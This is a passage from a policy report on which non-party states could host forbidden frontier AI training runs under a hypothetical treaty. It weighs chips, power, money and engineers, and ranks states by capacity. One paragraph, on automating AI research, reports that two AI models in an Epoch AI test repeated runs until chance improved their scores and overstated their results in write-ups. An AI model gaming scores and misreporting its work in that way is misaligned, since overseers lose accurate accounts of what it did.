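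France would also risk less than the others. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops, Britain's nuclear submarines carry American missiles, and Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. France has its own nuclear weapons. It is vulnerable to pressure from Europe instead, because it shares a market and a trade policy with 26 other states. Most of Mistral's planned customers are also European companies that could face sanctions.

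French politicians of most parties also want technology that doesn't depend on America, and Mistral markets itself on that promise. Closing its main project would be unpopular, but openly defying a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe might be more unpopular, particularly if public fear had led to the treaty. Elections make any forecast less certain because a new government could reverse the decision either way. The next presidential election is in April 2027.

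Under membership A, none of the five seems likely to refuse. A dispute over terms is easier to imagine. France, for example, might demand that Mistral be allowed to catch up with models that American companies already have. Under membership B, Japan and South Korea would have to stop while neighbouring China carried on. Finland faced the same problem when it gave up landmines and Russia did not. Japan and South Korea would probably still sign if the United States did, but they would keep the option of withdrawing in mind.

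Brazil is harder to predict. It rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for 30 years before joining in 1998, and in 2004 it stopped inspectors from seeing its centrifuges in full. In 2025 the United States imposed 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods over the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazil's courts convicted him anyway. China is Brazil's largest trading partner, so Brazil would have little reason to stay outside an agreement that China joined, but it might well wait if China did not join.

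### Which runs are within reach

The table assumes that the state in question is outside the agreement and that a cut-off begins in late 2026. For South Korea and Japan, membership A here means that everyone else has joined.

| Size of run | Membership A | Membership B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Feasible in all six | Feasible in all six |
| 10^26 FLOP | Feasible in France, plausible in South Korea and Japan, doubtful in Britain and Canada, out of reach in Brazil | The same, except that a Chinese developer might manage it in Brazil from 2027 |
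| 10^27 FLOP | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The finding that France could carry out a 10^26 FLOP training run is the firmest of these, because Mistral has the chips, the site and a team that has trained models at almost a tenth of that scale. South Korea and Japan would have to combine chips from several sites or owners. Britain would need Nscale's delivery to arrive before the cut-off, and Canada would depend on American operators.

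A 10^27 FLOP training run would take Mistral about 20 months on its 18,000 GB200s, far longer than developers find worthwhile. France could become able to host a run of this size in a practical time in 2028, if the Fouju data center opens on time and Nvidia has already delivered the chips. South Korea could be able to sooner, since about half of the 260,000 chips it was promised would be enough if they were as fast as GB300s. The parties to the agreement could prevent both by cutting off chip supplies early, but they would have to be willing to treat an ally as a haven before it had trained anything.

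## Engineers: how many are needed and whether a haven could attract them

The UAE and India may soon have enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, but neither has a team that has done one. Engineers are harder to count than chips, but developers publish lists of contributors, which give a rough idea of how many people a run takes.

### The jobs in a training run

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is one of the few documents from a leading American developer that credits people by task. It names about 280 people. Fewer than 20 were core contributors to pretraining. About ten worked on enlarging the computing cluster, and a similar number watched for faults during training, which the report calls "training run babysitting".

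DeepSeek credited about 200 people for its V3 model in 2024. About 150 did research and engineering, and the rest labelled data or handled business and legal matters. The table divides a team of roughly that size into jobs. The ranges are rough estimates based on these two lists.

| Job | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster operation | 15–30 | Replacing failed parts, keeping the network and storage running |
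| Distributed-training software | 15–30 | Dividing the model among thousands of chips, restarting after faults |
| Data | 20–50 | Collecting, filtering and mixing text, code and images |
| Pretraining research | 15–30 | Choosing the model's design and settings through small trial runs |
| Reinforcement learning | 30–60 | Building practice tasks and training the model on them |
| Evaluation | 10–20 | Testing whether each version is better than the last |
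| Total | 105–220 | |

The first two jobs probably depend most on experience. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, so a cluster of that size needs skilled people on call at all hours.

Small teams can train useful models. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 people, eight of them core contributors, for a model that writes code. Teams at the largest companies are much bigger. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists about 100 contributors with surnames up to "Jain", which suggests 200 to 300 in all, and Gemma is only Google's family of smaller open models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, a flagship model, named over 3,000. Such lists include many people who played minor parts, so a haven would need far fewer than 3,000.

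DeepSeek's team also seems to be growing. V3's list has 32 names from A to H, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 50, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 83. If those names are still about a sixth of the total, V4 had around 300 contributors and V4.1-Flash around 500, though the company may have started crediting more kinds of work.

Even these runs were far below 10^26 FLOP. V4.1-Flash has up to 16 billion active weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and would have needed to train on 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A team of 100 to 200 could probably manage a run ten times larger, but only if a few dozen of its members had operated very large clusters before.

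### What a new team could copy

A new team can learn a great deal from public sources. The standard software for dividing a model among chips is open source, and DeepSeek publishes its models' designs down to the number of layers and the learning rate at each stage. Developers also release finished models that others can train further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes doing this with the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend machines. This is relevant to a haven supplied by China, although further training is easier than training a model from scratch.

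The leading companies keep most of their methods secret. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four.

Data is harder to copy than algorithms. DeepSeek used no new algorithms in the later stages of training V4.1-Flash. It attributes essentially all of the gains from those stages to better training tasks and environments (simulated workplaces in which the model practises), some of which it built from the work sessions of its employees and partner companies. A haven could build environments too, but it would need people doing demanding work with its model every day.

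Engineers learn some things only by running large clusters. DeepSeek found two ways to stop V4's training from becoming unstable, but writes that the principles behind them "remain insufficiently understood". A few months later it trained V4.1-Flash with no instability. Meta published the log of a 2022 run on 992 chips, in which engineers had to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. A newcomer can study that log, but it describes a cluster one-thirtieth the size needed for a 10^26 run.

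The chip industry shows how much know-how a few experienced people can bring to a new employer. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at TSMC, left for Samsung, and a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he joined SMIC in China, which began making 14-nanometre chips about two years later. SMIC's existing engineers and foreign machines also contributed to that progress.

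### How quickly new teams have caught up

xAI is the best example of a new team reaching the frontier. It launched publicly in July 2023 with 12 founders, most of whom had worked at leading AI laboratories. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months. In February 2025, 19 months after its launch, it released Grok 3, which was briefly at or near the top of public rankings.

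DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about 18 months after its founding, but its parent, a hedge fund, had already spent years buying chips and hiring engineers. DeepSeek did not depend on foreign recruits. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found in 2025 that more than half of the people credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

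Meta had chips, money and one of the world's largest AI research groups, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. It created a new laboratory that June and hired aggressively from its competitors. The laboratory released its first model about nine months later. A haven with plenty of chips could also produce disappointing models, and would find it much harder to solve the problem by hiring.

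The Gulf institutes have been less successful at staying close to the frontier. Falcon 180B was among the best open models when it came out in 2023, but no Emirati model has since come near the best American ones. Several of the engineers behind the first Falcon models came from a Paris company, LightOn, and left in 2023 to found their own start-up. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, which lets it hire people who do not want to move to Abu Dhabi. If the United States and France joined an agreement, they could close these laboratories or forbid work on large models there.

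All of these teams recruited legally and bought chips on the open market. A haven starting from scratch after a cut-off would probably need two or three years to assemble a team. It could be ready in months if most of an existing team moved together.

### Where researchers work and move

Stanford HAI's report counts people outside China who have produced AI research, patents, datasets or models. It gives their movement between countries as a 12-month rolling average, which the table multiplies by 12.

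| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net gain or loss over the year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
| Brazil | 11,100 | −43 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 |
| UAE | 3,090 | +31 |

Few of these people have worked on a large language model, since the count includes specialists in medical imaging, security and many other fields. Even if the UAE's net gain of 31 people for the year consisted entirely of suitable engineers, they would fill less than a third of a small frontier team. Relative to its population, though, the UAE already has slightly more AI authors and inventors than France.

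The United States' gain fell from about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. Those who stopped coming do not seem to have gone to the possible havens instead, because no other country in the data gained more than 62 people in all of 2025.

These figures do not include Russia. To replace the specialists it lost in 2022, Russia would have to persuade emigrants to return during the war that caused many of them to leave.

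An older count by MacroPolo, an American think tank, covers a narrower elite, the top fifth of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% were working in the United States and 28% in China by then. Under membership A, the two leading parties would therefore have roughly 70% of these researchers on their territory. MacroPolo also found that only about a fifth of Indian AI researchers worked in India, so India has a large group abroad that it could try to bring home.

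### Pay, visas and living conditions

Rich states could match any salary. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $200 million each over several years. Most engineers earn far less. A haven that paid 150 people an average of $5 million a year would spend $750 million a year, a little less than the price of the H100s for a 10^26 run. The UAE could easily afford that, but one year of it would use up most of the IndiaAI Mission's total budget.

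The UAE charges no income tax and offers skilled foreigners ten-year residence. Saudi Arabia has a similar scheme. Americans who moved there would still have to file American tax returns and pay American tax on most of a salary that large. The war with Iran has made the Gulf less attractive, particularly to people who have families and would be working beside a likely target.

India has an advantage in recruiting from its diaspora, because its citizens need no visa to return and people of Indian origin with foreign passports can usually get permission to live and work there indefinitely. The United States also made it harder for American employers to hire from India in September 2025, when it introduced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. France offers a comfortable life and needs fewer recruits because the AI company Mistral is already there. Almost no engineers would choose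 to move to Iran or North Korea, and American passports are not valid for travel to North Korea without special permission.

### What parties could forbid

American law already restricts what "US persons" may do abroad, even when they export nothing. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees, American companies and anyone in the United States. US persons need a licence to support certain foreign weapons programmes. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that they might also need one to help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if they knew the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

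That precedent is too narrow for an agreement, which would have to cover any forbidden training run in any country that hasn't joined. The rules also change with a country's standing. According to the Federal Register text, when the UAE left one restricted group in July 2026, Americans could support missile work there that had previously needed a licence. The text places no limits on helping to train models.

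The most relevant test came in October 2022, when the United States barred US persons without a licence from helping to develop or make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew staff from the memory-chip maker YMTC. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura reportedly took its American engineers off development projects. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

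Some of those affected stayed. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and continued to run the company. China's chip industry lost badly needed foreign help, but in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. The 2022 rule worked fast on employees of Western companies, whose employers could recall them, but less well on people whose careers and families were in China. A haven where few Americans had such ties would probably lose most of them at once.

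Rules that cover US persons also stop applying to foreigners on temporary work visas once they leave the United States. An Indian engineer at an American laboratory is a US person while in California, but not after flying home to Bengaluru. The agreement's parties would need contracts, secrecy laws or sanctions to reach that engineer. China could act more directly by refusing to let people leave. DeepSeek reportedly had some of its staff hand over their passports in 2025.

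Governments do prosecute individuals. Three former American intelligence and military personnel who had worked on hacking for DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi company, agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid trial. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, was sentenced in 2022 to more than five years in prison for giving a talk on cryptocurrency in Pyongyang. The DarkMatter case also shows that the UAE has hired Americans for sensitive work before.

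### Would a ban push researchers abroad?

A ban would end the main projects of several thousand people, and some would look for somewhere to continue their work. The closest historical case is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left tens of thousands of weapons scientists poor or unemployed. The political scientists Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Few seem to have gone. Western governments had set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, and Ball and Gerber found that scientists with Western grants were less willing to work for these states.

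AI researchers would need money less than the Russians did, and the UAE or France would be much more pleasant places to move to than North Korea. The limits the US placed on federal funding for stem cell research in 2001 may be a better guide to how well-paid scientists react to restrictions. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in California, moved to Cambridge that year, and Singapore recruited several others. Most American researchers stayed, partly because they could still get private and state money. Researchers under a ban on frontier training would have no such alternative, but they would be breaking the law by moving to continue their work, whereas Pedersen's move was legal.

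Most researchers would probably stay at home and work on permitted uses of AI, but a haven needs only a few. If 5,000 people in the world have useful experience of frontier training (a guess, since nobody publishes a count), a team of 100 is 2% of them. A haven could recruit that many from people who strongly opposed the agreement, particularly if a well-known founder led them.

The parties could reduce the number of researchers who leave by paying them to stay, as the Moscow centre did. Paying all 5,000 of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. The parties would have to act before the ban took effect, because engineers who had already settled abroad would be much harder to bring back.

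### Could AI do the missing engineers' work?

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argues that AI has automated a major part of AI research and speeds up everyone who does that research. It cites estimates that the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate grew from those that take a person 30 seconds in 2022 to those that take about 12 hours in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents at OpenAI log 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human research work.

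Inventing methods is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to devise a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The comparison was a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no improvement.

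Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. Two newer models that probably knew the paper still did not fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. The test covers one technique, and Owen and Bye expect rapid progress. Each model had less than a twenty-thousandth of the chip-hours in a 10^26 run, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI could operate a large cluster.

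Google DeepMind reported in the same month that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. In November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI speeds up many steps while others still depend on people and limit the overall pace.

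Checking AI agents' work may be a haven's worst bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised productivity, but that after adoption reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A haven with 20 experienced engineers and thousands of agents would need those 20 to find the agents' mistakes. AI would help such a team do the work of a larger one, but it would help much less if nobody on the team had trained a large model before.

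A haven could also lose access to the best models. American companies could close its accounts on the day of a cut-off, and under membership A, Chinese companies would do the same. The haven could keep any open models it had downloaded and run them on a few servers. Open models are good enough to help its engineers, since DeepSeek already uses agents to build and check training environments. But this help would stay at about that level until the haven trained a better model, while a team in a party state could use newer models for any research the agreement still allowed.

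### Engineers or chips?

Iran and North Korea could probably obtain a few hundred chips, so for a 10^24 FLOP training run they are limited more by engineers than by chips. The UAE, Russia, France, South Korea and Japan already have the engineers and chips for a run of that size.

At 10^26 FLOP, chips are a tighter limit than engineers for Russia, which has a capable team, and for Qatar and Brazil. Iran and North Korea lack both, and could not use engineers without a cluster. For the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India, engineers will probably become the tighter limit by late 2027 if planned chip deliveries arrive. France has enough of both, provided that Mistral's staff are willing to continue. Malaysia would need a foreign team, whose home government could forbid it to go.

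Membership B eases the shortage of engineers more than the shortage of chips. China has thousands of suitable engineers and could send 100 of them abroad without much harm to its own companies, but every Huawei chip it exports is one that a Chinese customer wanted. Chips still limit a 10^27 run everywhere outside China for now, because no candidate there controls 320,000 H100-equivalents.

Shortages of engineers and chips make each other worse. An inexperienced team that got only 20% of peak speed from 32,000 H100s would need six months for a training run that experts could finish in three, and failed attempts would add more time. Spare chips can make up for this waste, so the problem is most serious for a state that has barely enough chips and can't get more. Such a state would gain more from ten experienced engineers than from another thousand chips.

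## How to rank states by their capacity to host

The parties to an agreement would want to know which non-parties to watch most closely. Several organisations publish figures that could be used to rank states, but they collect this data to study markets and investment. Most of these figures include chips that a foreign company could lock or abandon on the day of a cut-off.

### Chips sold, imported and owned

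Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were probably running, since new chips take roughly three months to install.

Epoch used customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips since 2022, including the chips China makes itself. It puts the United States at 72% and China at about 10%. If the other countries' combined share was still 18% at the end of 2025, they had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, over 100 times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Import data show where chips arrived, but not who controls them. They also miss chips that smugglers disguise on both sides of a border.

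Ownership data are a poor guide to which countries host AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, about a third of it Google's, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, leave out smuggled chips and do not record where chips are. A Microsoft data centre in Johor therefore counts as American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, which is an even poorer guide to host countries.

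China's share depends heavily on the measure. It had 15% of the performance of the AI clusters that Pilz and colleagues listed in 2025, but 10% by Epoch's customs data and 5% by ownership. Smuggled chips, about 3% of the world total by Epoch's median estimate, may explain much of the gap between the customs and ownership figures.

The ideal measure of a haven's capacity is the number of chips on its territory that belong to companies its government can direct. Neither import data nor ownership data gives that number, so the table uses figures from reports on individual sites and companies, expressed as a share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

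| State | Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | All owners, if AI chips use a tenth of data-centre power | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| UAE | The GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 | 89,000 | 0.4% |
| India | Reliance's first batch and the IndiaAI Mission's H100s and H200s | 39,000–89,000 | 0.2–0.4% |
| France | Mistral's main cluster | 35,000–49,000 | 0.2% |
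| South Korea | Chips bought under the government's 2025 programme | 26,000 | 0.1% |
| Russia | All owners, before the October 2026 strikes | 5,000–25,000 | 0.02–0.1% |
| Japan | SoftBank, July 2025 | 14,000 | 0.07% |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.03% |
| Brazil | Pégaso | 600 | 0.003% |

These shares are too high for December 2026 because Nvidia's output this year has more than doubled the world total. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Canada, Iran and North Korea have published too little data to estimate even a rough share.

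The chips in the table make up about a tenth of the 3.6 million outside the United States and China. Most of the rest probably belong to American cloud companies or are in countries that nobody considers likely havens. But enough chips remain unaccounted for to form several clusters capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

A state's share of the world's computing power is also a poor guide to what it can train, because that share shrinks whenever other countries buy more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

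### Clusters, megawatts and models

Data on individual clusters come closer to what a ranking needs, because they give the location and often the owner. State of AI's *Compute Index*, for example, lists 8,192 H100s running at Yotta in India and separates them from chips on order. But Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data include only 10–20% of the world's total performance. The data also miss more clusters in countries that disclose little. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in these data as a lower bound for this reason, and the same presumably applies to Russia and Iran.

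Figures for data-centre power are easier to find, but they include ordinary business computing. The UAE is a more likely host than Malaysia, where foreign companies control much of the capacity, even though Malaysia ranks higher by this measure. Malaysia has 1.4 gigawatts running, three times as much as Saudi Arabia and six times as much as Khazna, the main Emirati operator.

Another approach is to count the places where cloud companies rent out AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions offering AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. This count makes AI computing capacity look much more evenly spread than Epoch's 72% and 10% do, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with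 a hundred thousand. Many regions also belong to the American companies that would leave a haven first.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run. It assigns each model to the home country of its main developer, so it is some evidence of where the engineers are but not of where the hardware is. Falcon 180B, for example, counts as Emirati although its developers rented the chips from Amazon.

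Broader comparisons of the AI industry also depend on whether they count headquarters or production. Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 137 elements. They link Swiss companies to nine of them but find only one on Swiss territory, whereas they link Vietnamese companies to one and find four in Vietnam. Switzerland would therefore rank far ahead of Vietnam by headquarters but behind it by production.

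### How one list went wrong

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the UAE second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all companies combined had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The ten countries on the list total 79 million, about five times the number that were running.

The list's other columns show that some of its figures are wrong. It lists 188,000 chips for the UAE. To supply the total computing power listed, each chip would have to be as fast as 123 H100s, but a GB300 is only about as fast as 2.5. For Saudi Arabia, it lists 2.4 gigawatts of power for AI, five times the official figure for all data centres in the kingdom combined in early 2026.

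TRG Datacenters almost certainly counted planned sites as if they were running. It took its data from Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which includes planned clusters. The Federal Reserve, using the same source, puts existing and planned capacity in separate charts. TRG's 6.4-gigawatt figure for the UAE includes 5 gigawatts from the campus announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Eighteen months later, Epoch still counted no working chips at Stargate UAE, the first part of that campus. The chip totals are probably so low because many plans include a site's power but not its number of chips.

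The error also changed the order of the countries. China came seventh with 400,000 H100-equivalents, behind India, although Huawei's Horinger site alone has about 81,000. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little is known about Chinese plans. A list that mixes planned and running chips therefore ranks countries higher if they announce large projects.

Later versions made the mistake harder to see. Voronoi, a site for sharing charts, wrote that the ten countries "collectively operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s.

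### Where data centres make money

Two economic models published in 2026 rank countries as places to build data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, by Lokshin of the World Bank, models trade in computing among 85 countries.

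Speed matters most in the Carnegie model. In the United States, each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. The UAE ranks first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because it builds fastest. It takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

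The states are so close in value that modest delays change their order. Building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second, and building a year slower would drop the United States from second to fifth. In the authors' scenario of a long war in the Gulf, with a year's delay, higher building costs and expensive insurance, the UAE drops to sixth. The timelines are also uncertain. The estimate for India's grid rests mostly on two projects by one company, and the authors have only moderate to low confidence in their figures for countries other than the United States.

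Lokshin finds that the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20% between countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. The cheapest producer in his model is Kyrgyzstan, which has 5 megawatts of data centres, enough for about 3,600 H100s. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment despite middling costs. He concludes that poorer countries are held back because they lack credibility, in the form of stable rules, dependable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with the customers' governments.

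In both models, cheap electricity matters less than most people think, but the models differ on what matters more. The Carnegie model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue anywhere, so it can't account for customers who distrust the host. In Lokshin's model, distrust acts as an extra cost and eliminates nearly all the exports that low-cost developing countries could otherwise sell to rich ones. The Carnegie model also assumes that a large technology company pays for the site and can raise money at about 6% a year after inflation, while Lokshin considers local operators whose financing may cost 10 percentage points more.

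For a haven, Lokshin's assumptions are closer to the truth, since the American companies would have left. But both models estimate where a company could profitably serve customers, not whether a government could defy an agreement, and a government that wants one forbidden AI model may not care about profit. Lokshin estimates that the extra 10 percentage points of interest add $0.29 to the hourly cost of running a chip. Over 32,000 H100s and 90 days, that comes to $20 million, which a government could easily afford, though the added cost would put a cloud company at a serious disadvantage.

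The features that earn a state a high rank in these models can also make it easier to stop. The UAE attracts investors partly because American companies build and operate data centres there, and those companies would obey an American order to leave. A state that refused to join the agreement would also lose much of the credibility that attracted investors.

Building speed does matter before a cut-off. If companies approved sites in December 2026 and the Carnegie estimates held, the Emirati site would open in October 2028 and a South Korean one in April 2030. If an agreement took effect in 2029, only the Emirati site would be running by then. A 100-megawatt site would hold around 37,000 GB200s, three times as many as a 10^26 run would need to finish in 90 days.

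### Average or weakest link

A better ranking starts with the size of the training run. Nearly every candidate has enough chips for 10^24 FLOP and none has enough for 10^27, so 10^26 separates them best. A ranking for 10^26 FLOP will need replacing within a few years, though, because copying existing models is getting cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which concludes that "a determined state can always build last year's model", estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be copied for single-digit millions in 2026.

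The scores below are judgements about late 2026 under membership A, except that South Korea and Japan are scored as if every other state were inside the agreement. A score of 0 means the state has almost none of what a 10^26 run needs, 1 means it falls well short, 2 means it is doubtful that it has enough, 3 means it probably has enough, and 4 means it clearly has enough. Chips count only if a local company or the government could keep running them after foreign operators left.

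| State | Chips | Power | Money | Engineers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| India | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 | 2 |
| UAE, South Korea, Japan | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Russia | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
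| Qatar | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Iran | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| North Korea | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

Britain ties with India for second place by average score, ahead of the UAE. By lowest score, it falls behind the UAE and ties with Russia and Malaysia, because it lacks the chips that Google DeepMind's engineers would need. Qatar ties with Malaysia on average because its high score for money offsets its low score for chips.

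Ranking states by their lowest score suits the question better than ranking them by their average. A training run needs chips, power, money and engineers at the same time, and more of one rarely makes up for a complete lack of another. For example, after a cut-off in chip supplies, Qatar could not buy 32,000 H100s from any legal supplier, despite its wealth. Nearly every candidate has 45 megawatts and a billion dollars to spare, so an average mostly rewards states for resources that don't distinguish them.

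There are two good objections to this rule. First, a state can partly make up for a shortage. If it has too few chips, it can run them for longer, and skilled engineers can get more out of each one. Second, a rich state can buy chips until the day of the cut-off, so a single large delivery could raise Qatar's chip score from 0 to 4. The average may therefore be a reasonable guide to which states could catch up in the years before an agreement.

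The other objection to the rule is that one wrong estimate can decide a state's rank. Britain would move level with France if Nscale's 23,000 GB300s arrived in time and the government could run them without Microsoft. But the UAE would stay at 2 even if G42 turned out to operate all 35,000 of its authorised chips, because it would still have too few experienced engineers. The rule is most useful for identifying which missing input to keep from each state.

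Replacement chips matter little for a single training run, but a state that wanted to keep up with the frontier would need them constantly. Under membership A, every candidate would score 0 or 1 for replacement chips. Under membership B, Russia and Iran could gain a supplier if China had chips to spare, but India would gain little.

Willingness is better scored separately. It can change with one election, and averaging it with the other scores would raise North Korea's result even though it has no cluster to train on. Under membership A, North Korea, Iran and perhaps Russia have the least to lose by refusing to join, but each scores 0 or 1, while France and India score highest and have much more to lose. If China stayed out, this pattern would weaken because India, South Korea and Japan would be less willing to join.

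### The candidates compared

The next table gives the likely result for each state if it stayed outside and a cut-off began in late 2026.

| State | 10^24 FLOP, A or B | 10^26 FLOP, A | 10^26 FLOP, B | 10^27 FLOP, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible | No; perhaps 2028 if the Fouju campus opens before a cut-off |
| India | Feasible | Possible with Reliance's chips | Much the same | No; perhaps 2027–28 if orders arrive first |
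| UAE | Feasible | Possible if Emirati operators run enough chips | Possible, with Chinese chips as a second route | No; perhaps 2028 if Stargate UAE is finished |
| South Korea | Feasible | Plausible | Plausible | No; possible before 2028 if promised chips arrive |
| Japan | Feasible | Plausible | Plausible | No |
| United Kingdom, Canada | Feasible | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Malaysia | Feasible | Possible if a local company controls enough chips | Probably feasible for a Chinese developer | No |
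| Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore | Feasible | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Feasible | Unlikely before late 2027 | Possible with Huawei's help, but slow | No; perhaps 2028 if the AMD expansion opens before a cut-off |
| Russia | Feasible | Unlikely | Only if China supplies the chips | No; perhaps 2030 with Chinese chips |
| Qatar | Probably feasible | No, without a large purchase first | Only if China gives it priority | No |
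| Brazil | Feasible | No | Possible for a Chinese developer from 2027 | No |
| Iran, North Korea | Probably feasible | Very unlikely | Only if China supplies the chips | No; not before about 2030 |

Other states could join this list quickly. Lokshin notes that Armenia is deploying 50,000 AI chips in a $4 billion project. If the chips are at least as fast as H100s, together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under two months. Whether Armenia counts as a serious candidate would then depend on who operates the chips and whether they form one cluster.

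### Signs that a state is moving up

The clearest early sign would be a change in who buys the chips. If a local company or a ministry ordered about 13,000 GB300s for a single site, that would be enough for a 10^26 run that no foreign operator could shut down. The UAE deserves particular attention because its ministries need no licence. Unusually large orders of spare parts would also be suspicious, since a company that expects normal deliveries has little reason to store years of replacements.

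A change of operator could matter as much as a new delivery of chips. If Emirati staff took over running Stargate UAE from OpenAI and Oracle, the country would control far more computing power without importing any chips. The only evidence of the change might be a contract or a series of job advertisements. Chips a state already has at several sites would also become more useful for training if they were moved to one site or if very fast cables connected the sites.

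Large purchases from Huawei would show that a state was preparing to do without American suppliers, but small ones mean little because many countries already use Huawei equipment for ordinary computing. A team of Huawei engineers staying for months at a large cluster would be stronger evidence, particularly in Saudi Arabia or the UAE, where it would go against earlier promises.

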